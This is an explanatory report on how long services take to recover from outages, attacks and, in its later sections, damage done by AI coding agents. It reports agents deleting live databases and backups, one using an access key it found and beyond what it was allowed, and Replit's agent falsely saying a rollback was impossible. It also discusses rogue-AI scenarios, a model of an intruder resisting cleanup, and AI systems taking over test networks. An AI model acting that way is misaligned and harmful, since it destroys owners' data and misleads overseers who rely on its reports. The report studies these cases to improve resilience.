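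Repair ships may also need a permit from the country whose waters they work in. This probably mattered little in Tonga, where the government wanted the repair, but a cable in waters that a hostile army controls could be as inaccessible as the Syvash wind farm.

In 2019 the mobile operator Digicel used satellites to restore full service to its customers about two weeks before the cable repair was complete. In 2022 it again used satellite links to restore calls and some internet access. A satellite link usually carries far less than a cable, so this was closer to partial than to full restoration. Tonga's second international cable landed in March 2026, more than four years after the eruption, according to *Expanding digital connectivity*, a page from AIFFP, the Australian government's infrastructure fund for the Pacific.

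### Large power transformers

Transformers change electricity's voltage so it can travel long distances efficiently and then be used safely. The largest weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers usually build them to order for a particular site. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report from a council that advises the US president, says buyers may wait two to four years, compared with months in 2020. One American factory quoted a wait of five years.

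| Period | Type of transformer | Typical wait for a new order |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Transformers on average | About 50 weeks |
| 2024 | Transformers on average | 120 weeks |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Power transformers | 128 weeks |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Step-up transformers at power stations | 144 weeks |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Small distribution transformers | 30 weeks |
| May 2026 | High-capacity units | Up to 4 years |

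The 2025 figures are from EE Power's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows*, and the 2026 figure is an estimate by the consultancy PwC, reported in pv magazine USA (2026). Distribution transformers, the small ones that serve streets and buildings, have become much easier to get since 2023, when the wait exceeded 100 weeks. Demand for large transformers has grown faster than factories can expand. US demand for step-up transformers rose by 274 per cent between 2019 and 2025. Manufacturers have announced nearly $1.8 billion of new North American factories, according to Power Magazine, but these take years to build.

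These waits are for ordinary commercial orders. In an emergency, a government could ask a manufacturer to send its next finished transformer to a blacked-out city, if the voltage and size were suitable. The waits are therefore a better guide to how long a utility would take to rebuild its reserves than to how long customers would be without power. Grid operators also plan for the loss of any single large transformer, so one failure usually causes no lasting outage.

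Several transformer failures at once are harder to reverse because utilities keep few spares. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the cost of buying and transporting large transformers stops some utilities from holding them in reserve. Spares are more useful if they fit many sites. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026) describes a US Department of Energy pilot with a few volunteer utilities to simplify specifications, but it concerns distribution transformers, which are already the easiest to replace.

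The longer a utility must wait for a new transformer, the more spares it needs. Suppose it has 200 large transformers and an average of one fails each year. If a replacement takes 50 weeks to arrive, the utility needs three spares to have at least a 95 per cent chance of covering every failure in that time. If it takes 128 weeks, the utility needs five. These figures assume that transformers fail independently, so either stock would be far too small if an attacker destroyed ten in one night.

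### How often software has destroyed machinery

A volcano, static electricity and leaking fuel caused some of the longest delays above. Digital faults can also destroy machinery, but the purely digital ones at GLONASS, Starlink and Anik F2 left the hardware unharmed, and operators reversed each within about a day.

In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States sent commands that repeatedly disconnected a large diesel generator from the grid and reconnected it out of step. The jolts wrecked it within minutes. The experiment, known as the Aurora test, showed that software commands alone can physically destroy equipment, though the researchers had chosen the target and nobody was trying to stop them.

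Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, destroyed centrifuges at a working plant where Iran enriched uranium. It changed the centrifuges' speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it ruined about 1,000 of them.

Only a few other cases are well documented. Johansmeyer's count of eight destructive operations at energy facilities includes attacks that damaged no machinery. The German government's information security office reported in 2014 that hackers had prevented a steelworks from shutting down a blast furnace properly, which caused massive damage. Accidents of this kind are also rare, but in 2016 the Japanese space telescope Hitomi spun until parts broke off, after its software misjudged its rotation and wrong thruster settings made the spin worse.

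Attackers have ruined small electronic devices more often than machinery, including some of the KA-SAT modems and the controllers at Polish wind and solar farms. Owners can usually buy these devices in quantity, so delivery and installation cause most of the delay. Attackers have probably destroyed more machinery than is publicly known, because armed forces and companies have reasons to keep quiet and a burnt-out motor may look like ordinary wear.

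Large machines are hard to destroy partly because they usually have protective equipment that disconnects them before they break, as happened to generators in Spain and Portugal in 2025. An attacker has to defeat that equipment and understand the particular machine, which criminals seeking a ransom seldom have a reason to do.

Recovery from a successful attack depends heavily on what was destroyed. Iran made its own centrifuges, thousands of them nearly identical, and soon replaced the broken ones. In the Lloyd's and Cambridge blackout scenario, hackers burn out 50 generators, which are far harder to replace. Johansmeyer judges the cost of that scenario against the 2003 blackout, but that blackout left most equipment intact, so it is a poor guide to how long such a repair would take.

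## What restoring service does not undo

Replacing a burnt-out transformer or a lost satellite reverses the outage, but not necessarily the harm it did. The harm is over only when the people affected are about as well off as they would have been without the outage. Some never will be, because a relative died or a stranger has read their medical records. Others lost money, which they may or may not earn back.

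### Failed emergency calls in Australia

On 18 September 2025, two years after an outage that cut off 10 million of its customers, Optus had its contractor Nokia upgrade part of its network. According to an independent review by Kerry Schott (RNZ, 2025), Optus gave Nokia incorrect instructions, and Nokia chose a method that shut down key equipment without redirecting the calls. Ordinary calls still went through by another path, but most calls to Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, failed.

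During the Optus outage, 455 of 605 emergency calls failed to connect over almost 14 hours, James reports in *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage*. Optus did not know about the problem for 13 of those hours, according to The Nightly (2026). Once it knew, it restored service in about an hour, close to Fastly's time in 2021. Ordinary calls still worked, which probably helped hide the fault. A phone that can't place an emergency call through its own network can switch to another, but many people would hang up during the 40 to 60 seconds of silence that Information Age reports callers heard before the switch.

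Police linked two deaths to the failed calls, down from four in early reports. An ambulance might not have saved either person, but restoring service could not give them another chance to call one. In July 2026 the Australian communications regulator, ACMA (2026), took Optus to court, alleging 1,005 breaches of its duties to connect and carry emergency calls. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per breach, or about A$251 million in total, which Optus would pay to the government.

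### Deaths in hospitals hit by ransomware

Synnovis runs blood tests and other laboratory work for hospitals in south-east London. Ransomware disabled its systems in June 2024, and two hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 procedures, according to Digital Health News' *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider*. Synnovis had fully restored its services by December.

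One patient of King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the attack. According to the statement in TechRadar's *Ransomware disruptions contributed to a patient death, NHS finds*, the hospital trust's investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) calls this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death.

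There have probably been many other deaths. Hospital patients are often very ill, so investigators looking at one death can rarely tell whether it would have happened anyway. Comparing thousands of patients works better. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, a University of Minnesota working paper, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay identified 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They linked these attacks to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

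The researchers compared patients who were in an attacked hospital when staff discovered the attack with patients who had left it in the previous five weeks. Patients with long stays are more likely to be in hospital on any given day and tend to be sicker, which would make this comparison misleading on its own. To correct for this, they made the same comparison at hospitals that had not been attacked, in the same state but outside the local market, and subtracted the difference they found there. As a check, they repeated the analysis using hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later.

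*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) found larger effects in its latest version, published in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, than in the working paper.

| Version | Comparison hospitals | Rise in deaths in hospital (percentage points) | Relative rise | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper | Same state, not attacked | 0.77 | 21 per cent | Includes zero |
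| Working paper | Attacked later | 1.2 | 36 per cent | – |
| 2026 article | Same state, not attacked | 1.27 | 34 per cent | 0.4 to 2.1 |
| 2026 article | Attacked later | 1.40 | 38 per cent | 0.5 to 2.3 |

For every 1,000 Medicare patients in hospital when an attack begins, the 2026 estimates imply 13 or 14 extra deaths. The first estimate is based on about 278,000 admissions and the second on about 1.4 million. Their confidence intervals, calculated here from the standard errors in the article's appendix, are wide but exclude zero. When Neprash and colleagues left out the two largest attacks, the estimates fell only slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 percentage points, but the first was no longer statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

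The working paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some of the extra deaths may have come only a few weeks early, or the longer measure may be too noisy to show the effect. The security company ThreatDown quotes an earlier estimate that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021, which is less than one death per attack over 74 attacks. Using the larger effects in the 2026 article or including patients with other insurance would raise the estimate.

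### Deaths during the Iberian blackout

Spain and Portugal restored their high-voltage grids within 16 hours of the blackout on 28 April 2025. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (2025), a study in the journal *Eurosurveillance*, estimated deaths in Spain using MoMo, a system that compares actual deaths with expected deaths. Over the three days from 28 April, there were 147 more deaths than expected, an excess of 4.2 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more, so the blackout may have caused anywhere from no deaths to several hundred.

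A more precise answer is hard to get from totals like these. If 147 excess deaths is 4.2 per cent above the expected number, about 3,500 deaths were expected over the three days. Chance alone would typically move a total of that size by about 60 in either direction, so 100 deaths caused by a blackout could easily go unnoticed in the total.

Counting individual cases can miss deaths that an outage caused indirectly. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, a preprint, mentions eight reported deaths across Spain and Portugal. It distinguishes direct causes, such as fires and failed medical equipment, from indirect ones, such as disrupted healthcare. Investigators can often recognise a direct death, but a death after delayed treatment is hard to tell apart from other patients' deaths, so eight is probably too low.

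### Stolen data stays stolen

Ransomware groups often copy data before they encrypt it, so that they can threaten to publish it. Restoring the owner's data does not remove the thief's copy. Data is easy to copy, and copying leaves no trace in the original, so even a thief who promises to delete the data can't prove that no other copy exists.

The attackers published the Synnovis data on 20 June 2024, 17 days after the attack. Synnovis obtained a court injunction against using or republishing it, which may deter newspapers and companies but probably not criminals. SC Media UK reports that the attack is thought to have compromised the data of more than 900,000 people, and that the published files included test results for sexually transmitted infections and details of cancer symptoms.

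Most of those people could not take precautions because nobody knew who they were. The files were fragmented and incomplete, and Synnovis needed more than a year to work out which hospitals and clinics they came from, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025). In November 2025, eleven months after the laboratories were back to normal, Synnovis was still contacting those hospitals and clinics, which then had to identify and notify their own patients.

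How permanent a leak is depends on what leaked. A company can change a stolen password within minutes, making the old one useless. A bank can replace a card number. Details of a planned merger lose their value once the merger is public. But a patient can't replace their medical history, and a diagnosis may remain sensitive for decades.

### A weakness with no earlier version to restore

Encryption makes stolen data useless to a thief only as long as nobody can break it. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

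Rolling back the software does not help, because the weaknesses are in the mathematics and every earlier version has them too. The fix is to switch to the new algorithms, which rely on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own switch several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Even two of the best-funded technology companies, with advance knowledge of the problem and all their services running, may therefore need up to seven months.

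Much of that time goes into finding out what has to change. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same switch. It tells them to first list everything that depends on cryptography, then assess the risks, check that their suppliers are ready and decide what to replace first. The NSA (2026) explains that some devices are especially difficult to switch. Many check a digital signature before they accept new software, and the algorithm for that check may be built into the hardware. If an attacker learns to forge the signature and the owner can't update the algorithm, the owner has to replace the device, much as Viasat's customers had to replace their modems.

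Switching to new encryption algorithms also protects only what people send afterwards. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. Suppose a spy recorded a clinic's encrypted traffic in 2025, the clinic changes its algorithms in 2027, and the spy breaks the old encryption in 2030. The new algorithms don't protect the recordings, so a record that should have stayed private for 50 years is exposed after five. It is not public whether the new discoveries make this possible.

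This is also a favourable case, because the people who found the weaknesses reported them and restricted access to the details. The companies point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. Someone else could find the same weaknesses and use them in secret, and the victims might not learn for years that they needed to repair anything.

### Sales postponed, moved and lost

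Some of the sales missed during an outage are made the next day, and some go to competitors. Only the rest are lost to the economy as a whole, although the company that failed also loses the sales that went to competitors. Headline estimates of what an outage cost often count all the missed sales.

The hospital study shows that an attacked hospital's losses can be very different from those across its market. Patient numbers at attacked hospitals fell by 17 to 25 per cent in the first week and recovered within two or three weeks. McGlave and colleagues estimated that an average hospital lost about $1.5 million, or 0.66 per cent of its annual revenue, not counting the cost of investigators and lawyers. But the number of emergency visits in the surrounding market hardly changed, because nearby hospitals treated nearly all the patients the attacked hospital would have seen, and most of the emergency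 revenue it lost went to them. Medicare's spending on inpatients across the market still fell by 4.4 per cent in the first week, though the evidence for that fall is weak. Some of it may represent care that patients never received.

Whether a business can make up postponed sales depends on its spare capacity. Suppose a factory that builds 1,000 cars a day closes for 20 working days, and all its customers are willing to wait. If overtime raises production to 1,100 a day, the factory can make up the 20,000 missed cars in 200 working days. If it was already running at its limit, it can never make them up. Even if the factory catches up, a small supplier with no income for a month can go bankrupt before orders return.

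### Why most outages leave little lasting harm

Johansmeyer could fairly reply that deaths and leaked diagnoses are exceptions, and much of the evidence supports him. Microsoft found no permanently lost business email after the Exchange Online outage. *Drop in ED visits, admissions seen in hospitals targeted by ransomware* (Gotkine, 2024) describes a study of eight attacks on Californian hospitals in which emergency visits and admissions fell only temporarily. Many ransomware attacks on hospitals cause little or no disruption, according to McGlave and colleagues. Neighbouring hospitals took in the displaced patients without a significant rise in deaths among their own patients.

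Some harm may be missing from this record because researchers have mostly followed hospitals for only weeks after an attack. A ward closure two years later would not appear in the existing results. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) describes a project Neprash is now leading on rural hospitals and those that serve poorer patients, many of which were already short of money.

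The length of an outage is a poor predictor of lasting harm. Nova Scotia Power needed more than 18 months to restore its systems, but its customers had electricity throughout. Optus's emergency calls failed for less than a day, but the people who called Triple Zero could not wait, most had no working substitute, and nobody had warned them that they would need one. Luck also matters, as thousands of emergency calls failed during CenturyLink's outage and investigators found no resulting deaths.

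Faster recovery prevents harm that builds up while a service is down. In a hospital, every day without test results puts more patients at risk, so restoring the laboratory a week sooner could save lives. Faster recovery does much less to limit the harm from stolen data. The intruder at Nova Scotia Power began copying files two days before releasing the ransomware, so even restoring every system within a minute of the first alarm would not have prevented the theft.

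## Do past outages predict recovery from a misbehaving AI?

Most of the outages so far came from human mistakes, faulty software, criminals or hostile states. AI agents have also begun to cause damage, usually by deleting one organisation's data. These cases are much smaller, but they are the most direct evidence of how people repair damage an AI system has caused.

### What AI agents have deleted, and what came back

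In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was testing an agent from Replit, which sells tools that build software from written instructions. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

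The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. LatestLY reproduces his post about the successful rollback, which is dated 18 July, like his post announcing the deletion. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. Since the rollback tool worked, the main obstacle was the agent's false answer. A more trusting customer might have started re-entering the records by hand.

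Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, lost the site behind his DataTalks.Club courses on 26 February 2026. He was using Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud equipment and keeps a list of what it has built. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The list was still on his old laptop, so Terraform began building duplicates of equipment that already existed. Grigorev stopped it and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to remove the duplicates. He also copied the original list to the new laptop, and the agent loaded it. That list described the real site, and the agent ran a command that deletes everything on it.

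The command deleted two and a half years of homework, projects and scores, along with the automatic backups. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post in Grigorev's newsletter alexeyondata, gives the timeline. The site went down at about 11 p.m. Ninety minutes later, Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his account. Restoring it took most of the next day, and the site was back about 24 hours after the deletion. Without that copy, he wrote, the data from older courses would have been permanently lost.

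PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, had a similar escape that April. Its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and the backups stored with it. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, describes the first 30 hours. The newest usable backup was three months old, and nobody could yet tell him whether the rest of the data could be recovered.

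Railway, which hosted the database, explains the deletion in Abdelwahab's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access key in a file on the user's computer and used it to send Railway a delete command. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but commands sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site, and it restored the database itself. Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

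Sources disagree about whether all the data was recovered. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by the security company Cyera, says that recovery took more than two days, relied partly on the three-month-old backup and left some recent data permanently lost. Railway says the customer has all its data. Railway has an interest in saying this, but Crane's announcement supports it, and the Cyera study may describe the situation before Railway found its copy.

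At least one other Railway customer was less fortunate. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, a customer asked for help with a database that the same kind of command had deleted on 13 April. The thread does not give the reason for the deletion. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. If Railway kept disaster backups for everyone, as Abdelwahab writes, a copy may have existed in this case too. Crane's post had been widely read by the time Railway recovered his data, and a small customer with no audience may not get the same effort.

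The kind of deletion also matters. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer, who had erased data inside a working database, asked Railway for the same kind of recovery. The customer was told that the two situations were very different, because Railway's snapshot was meant to protect against deletion of the whole storage volume.

The best-known case at a large company is also the most disputed. The Standard relays a Financial Times report that in mid-December 2025 engineers at Amazon Web Services let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief and affected only a tool for tracking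 cloud spending in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

The dispute is mostly about blame. The Decoder reports that Amazon told the Financial Times the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", but an agent could still have used those permissions to delete something it shouldn't have. A person with the same access could have made the same mistake, and recovery would presumably have taken as long. Neither account explains why it took 13 hours, so the case is weak evidence about what slows recovery.

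Some lost work was never recovered. In October 2026, an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish season of *The Challenge*, a television competition, weeks before its premiere. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* says the backup system had also failed. The raw footage survived, but editors had to re-edit the whole season. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* puts the lost work at "hundreds of days". The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead of AI.

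The following month, on 4 November, Claude deleted law professor William Baude's syllabus and a year of lecture notes after he asked it to renumber some pages. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that he recovered the files because Dropbox, his online storage service, kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach.

| Case | Loss | Recovery | Time | Means |
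|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Live database | The data | Same day as the first post | Built-in rollback |
| AWS, December 2025 | Environment of one service | The service | 13 hours (Financial Times) | Not published |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | 2.5 years of course data, and backups | The data | About 24 hours | Copy only Amazon could see |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Live database and backups | All data, according to Railway | More than 2 days | Railway's off-site copy |
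| *The Challenge*, October 2026 | Finished edit of a season | None of the edit | Editors had to redo the work | Raw footage |
| Baude, November 2026 | Syllabus and a year of notes | The files | Not published | Dropbox's earlier versions |

DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and Baude all recovered their data from copies that the agents had no permission to delete. Grigorev did not know his copy existed, and Crane had been told that Railway might not be able to help. Maersk was similarly lucky in 2017, when one domain controller survived because of a power cut. Recovery took about a day at DataTalks.Club and more than two days at PocketOS, which supports the optimistic view, but it might have been impossible in all three agent cases if the agents had had slightly more access.

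### Recovery tools in ordinary use

Famous cases are a poor sample because quiet recoveries rarely make the news. Halamish and Tokarev counted 188 publicly reported cases between September 2023 and May 2026 in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. They classed 65 of the incidents in their collection as deletions. Cyera sells protection against such losses. Counts also depend on what the compilers include. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has 487 records and separates harm that happened from researchers' demonstrations of possible harm.

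*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined whether recovery tools worked. It covered 38 coding agents and similar systems and collected 128 public reports of someone using a recovery tool in real work.

| Outcome | All tools | Resuming from a saved point | Rollback or undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial recovery | 54 | 13 | – |
| Failure | 45 | 13 | – |
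| Unclear | 10 | 0 | – |
| Total | 128 | 27 | 15 |

Hapuarachchi warns that most of these reports come from pages where users file complaints, and users rarely report there that an undo worked. The reports therefore don't give a failure rate, but they do show how recovery can go wrong. One user reversed a bad edit and lost their own unsaved work with it. Another found that the "revert" command undid the main agent's changes but left those of the helper agents it had started.

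None of the 38 systems could reverse an agent's effects on outside systems, a process researchers call compensation. If an agent has sent a payment, for example, restoring its files does not bring the money back. Somebody has to make a second payment to return it, and the recipient may have to agree. Researchers have tested compensation on benchmarks in three prototypes, but Hapuarachchi found no report of anyone relying on it in practice.

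*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 incidents from public complaints, and detection was late in many of these too. Nobody reported noticing a problem before the agent acted, and in 16 cases the user noticed only after the damage. Intervention fully contained the problem in six cases. Yan chose incidents with detailed records, so these numbers do not measure how common such failures are either.

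In one of Yan's cases, an agent wrote an invisible faulty character into a document. The user saved the file to the project's history and backups, and noticed the fault days later. Restoring the backup brought the fault back. Deleting a database sets off an alarm, but an agent that quietly alters one record in a thousand could leave its owner with months of backups and no easy way to tell which is the last good one.

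### When the intruder is still there

In all these cases the agent stopped once its command had run. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, ranks scenarios in which people lose control of an AI by severity and by "persistence", meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The mildest category, "deviation", covers limited harm that is fairly easy to contain, and all the deletions belong there. The middle category covers events that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, and no agent incident in the table comes close to it.

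The best evidence for that class comes from human attackers. The group that disabled Viasat's modems in 2022 kept obstructing the repair, and the attackers at the second Polish heat plant were still in the network while staff repaired the controllers.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let N be the number of machines, c the number that staff clean each day, and r the share of clean machines that the intruder takes back each day. If the intruder holds every machine at the start, the number of days until all are clean is

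T = ln(1 / (1 − rN/c)) / r

A slightly more capable intruder can make a slow recovery impossible to finish. Suppose there are 10,000 machines and staff can clean 500 a day. If no machines are retaken, they finish in 20 days. If the intruder retakes 2 per cent of the clean machines each day, they need about 26 days, and at 4.5 per cent they need about 51. At 5 per cent or more they never finish, because the intruder eventually retakes machines as fast as staff clean them.

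Defenders can avoid this by disconnecting the machines first, which brings r close to zero but extends the outage. Gruetzemacher's plan puts containment before recovery for a similar reason. How well disconnection works depends on whether the defenders can disconnect everything the intruder has reached.

### Shutting down the internet

Disconnecting an AI system that had spread around the world could mean shutting down the global internet. In a November 2025 study of last-resort responses to a rogue AI, RAND researcher Michael Vermeer found that such a shutdown would be hard to carry out and very costly.

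Nobody can shut down the whole internet from one place, because its tens of thousands of networks belong to different owners in different countries, and each operator can reliably disconnect only its own. A full shutdown would require rival governments to act together on a threat they might not agree existed. If some networks stayed online, BGP would find paths through them, as it did during the CenturyLink outage of August 2020. The redundancy that shortens ordinary outages would therefore make a deliberate shutdown hard to complete. An AI system with copies on many computers could also keep running on them while they were disconnected.

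A global shutdown would immediately stop card payments, deliveries and access to hospital records, and the people managing the response would lose many of their own means of communication. Restarting would be slow. Spain restored power in 2025 with electricity from France and Morocco, but after a global shutdown no country would have a working neighbour to help. Operators would have to bring back services that depend on one another while billions of devices tried to reconnect. Nobody has done this before, so no past outage gives a reliable estimate of how long it would take.

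Governments would also need to know who was attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they thought the attack came from China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. Many thought that existing capabilities were insufficient, and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because it had already spread so far.

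That pessimism partly reflects the design of the exercise, since the organisers decided how far the agents had spread before anyone could respond. There is better evidence that attribution is difficult. Britain and the EU took until July 2026 to name the agency they hold responsible for the attack on Poland's energy plants the previous December, and early reports had blamed a different one. Engineers have also mistaken their own errors for attacks, as Cloudflare's did in November 2025. Operators can often restore service without knowing who attacked them, but a government needs to know before it can make a good decision about whether to cut off its networks, retaliate or ask the other side for help.

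Participants prioritized faster analysis of AI and cyber incidents, which would shorten the wait for attribution. They also prioritized more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan written in advance, both of which would be useful no matter who the attacker was.

### A thousand victims and the same specialists

Most organisations hire outside specialists after a serious intrusion, which works because few victims need them in the same week. Suppose an attack hits 1,000 organisations, each needs 200 specialist-days of work, and 5,000 specialists are available. The work totals 200,000 specialist-days, so recovery takes 40 days even if nobody loses time to travel or poor coordination. An organisation hit alone could hire 20 specialists and finish in ten days.

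The order of work also affects the average wait. If the specialists spread themselves evenly across all the victims, every victim waits the full 40 days. If they work in teams of 20, they can serve 250 victims at a time, so the first group recovers after ten days and the average wait falls to 25 days. Someone then has to decide which organisations go first, and a bank might outbid a hospital for an earlier place.

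No past outage fully tests how quickly organisations could recover from a misbehaving AI. The CrowdStrike update hit thousands of organisations at once, but ordinary technicians could delete the faulty file by following a page of instructions. Ransomware recovery needs investigators, but criminals have usually attacked one victim at a time. NotPetya came closest, because it wiped machines at many companies on the same day. Johansmeyer says that most of those companies could largely operate again within weeks, which is roughly consistent with the 40 days in the example.

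Shared equipment can cause the same delay. Tonga would have waited longer for its repair ship in 2022 if another country had needed it at the same time. Utilities order large transformers from the same few factories, so several blacked-out regions would compete for the next ones built.

### Backups and control planes as targets

Attackers have often targeted what a repair depends on, including the backups at Delta-Montrose and Nova Scotia Power and the communication devices at Polish wind and solar farms. The record of past outages includes these cases, so only part of it is too optimistic a guide to recovery from a misbehaving AI. That part is the outages that operators fixed in minutes or hours, such as Fastly's, in which nothing threatened the tools they used for the repair.

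Neither of the agents that deleted data at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS seems to have been targeting the backups. In each case, the same command, with the same permissions, removed both the database and the backups attached to it. A careless agent may therefore destroy backups that would have survived a broken disk. An agent trying to obstruct recovery would look for backups it could delete this way.

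A deliberate attack on a control plane could be worse than the accidents that locked out engineers at Facebook in 2021 and Rogers in 2022. Facebook took about six hours to restore its first service and Rogers about 16, with nobody opposing them. An attacker with the same access could change the routers' passwords, erase their configurations and disable the out-of-band connections first. Engineers could still visit the sites, as they did in both outages, but they would have more to repair.

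### Reasons to expect faster recovery

There is also good reason to expect future recoveries to go better than past ones, because operators usually fix the weakness that an incident exposed. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, no matter how the command is sent. Replit began separating test databases from live ones within days of its incident. Grigorev's system now rebuilds his database from the backup every night and checks that the copy can be read, a test that few much larger organisations run.

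Operators often learn from their own failures, but only sometimes, and slowly, from those of other companies. Replit's changes in July 2025 did not help PocketOS nine months later. Railway itself offered a 48-hour delay on its website but had not extended it to the route that software used.

Attacks by people using AI have not yet required new defences. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that such attacks had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency called them faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This is encouraging for organisations that follow such practice, but many do not. The finding is also about keeping attackers out, so it is weaker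 evidence about how quickly a victim recovers.

Most errors by AI agents are also not hostile. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 working sessions, found that the most common cause of problems was failure to follow instructions. Mistakes in operating the computer, such as using a wrong path or running a check against the wrong target, made up less than 3 per cent of the problems, and the agents corrected about a fifth of these themselves. An agent that makes such errors does not hide from its users or resist repair, but it can still obstruct recovery by confidently giving a false answer, as Replit's agent did.

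It is uncertain how long most incidents will stay this mild, because the ability to carry out a serious attack has grown quickly. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April.

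At that price, attacking the 1,000 organisations in the earlier example would cost about $168,000. At an invented rate of $1,500 a day per specialist, the recovery would cost $300 million. Real attacks would be harder than the test because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test makes simultaneous attacks on many victims more plausible, but it ended when the models got in, so it provides little evidence about whether they could stay there while people tried to remove them.

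AI could shorten recovery most by speeding up diagnosis. Rogers needed about 14 hours to find the cause of its 2022 outage and less than two more to restore the first customers. If an AI system had found the cause in one hour, service would have begun to return in about three hours instead of 16. But the engineers were slow partly because they could not get the routers' error logs, and an AI system without the logs would have had the same problem. An AI system also can't make physical repairs, such as replacing a modem at a wind farm.

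Software repair in 2026 has a similar bottleneck. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that, of the AI-discovered flaws Anthropic listed publicly, only 217 were marked as fixed, while another 4,866 had been reported to the software's maintainers. So about 4 per cent had a fix. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but someone still has to confirm each one, write a correction that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. Most of the unfixed flaws will probably do no harm, since attackers exploit only a small share of those recorded.

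Rushing to patch flaws before attackers use them can itself cause downtime, experts told Walker (2026) for *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*. Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 began this way. Walker found no evidence of AI-assisted hacking behind a run of outages at banks, airlines and Microsoft in November 2026, which the companies and agencies mostly blamed on software updates and overload.

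Handing the repairs to AI agents would remove some of the delay, but several of the deletions above began as repairs. Grigorev's agent was cleaning up duplicates, the PocketOS agent was trying to get past a password or key problem, and Halamish and Tokarev say that Kiro was troubleshooting. To restore a live system quickly, an agent needs permission to change it, and that permission also lets the agent delete the system. Operators can reduce the danger by letting the agent diagnose the fault and propose a fix while a person approves anything destructive. Grigorev now does this and runs every destructive command himself.
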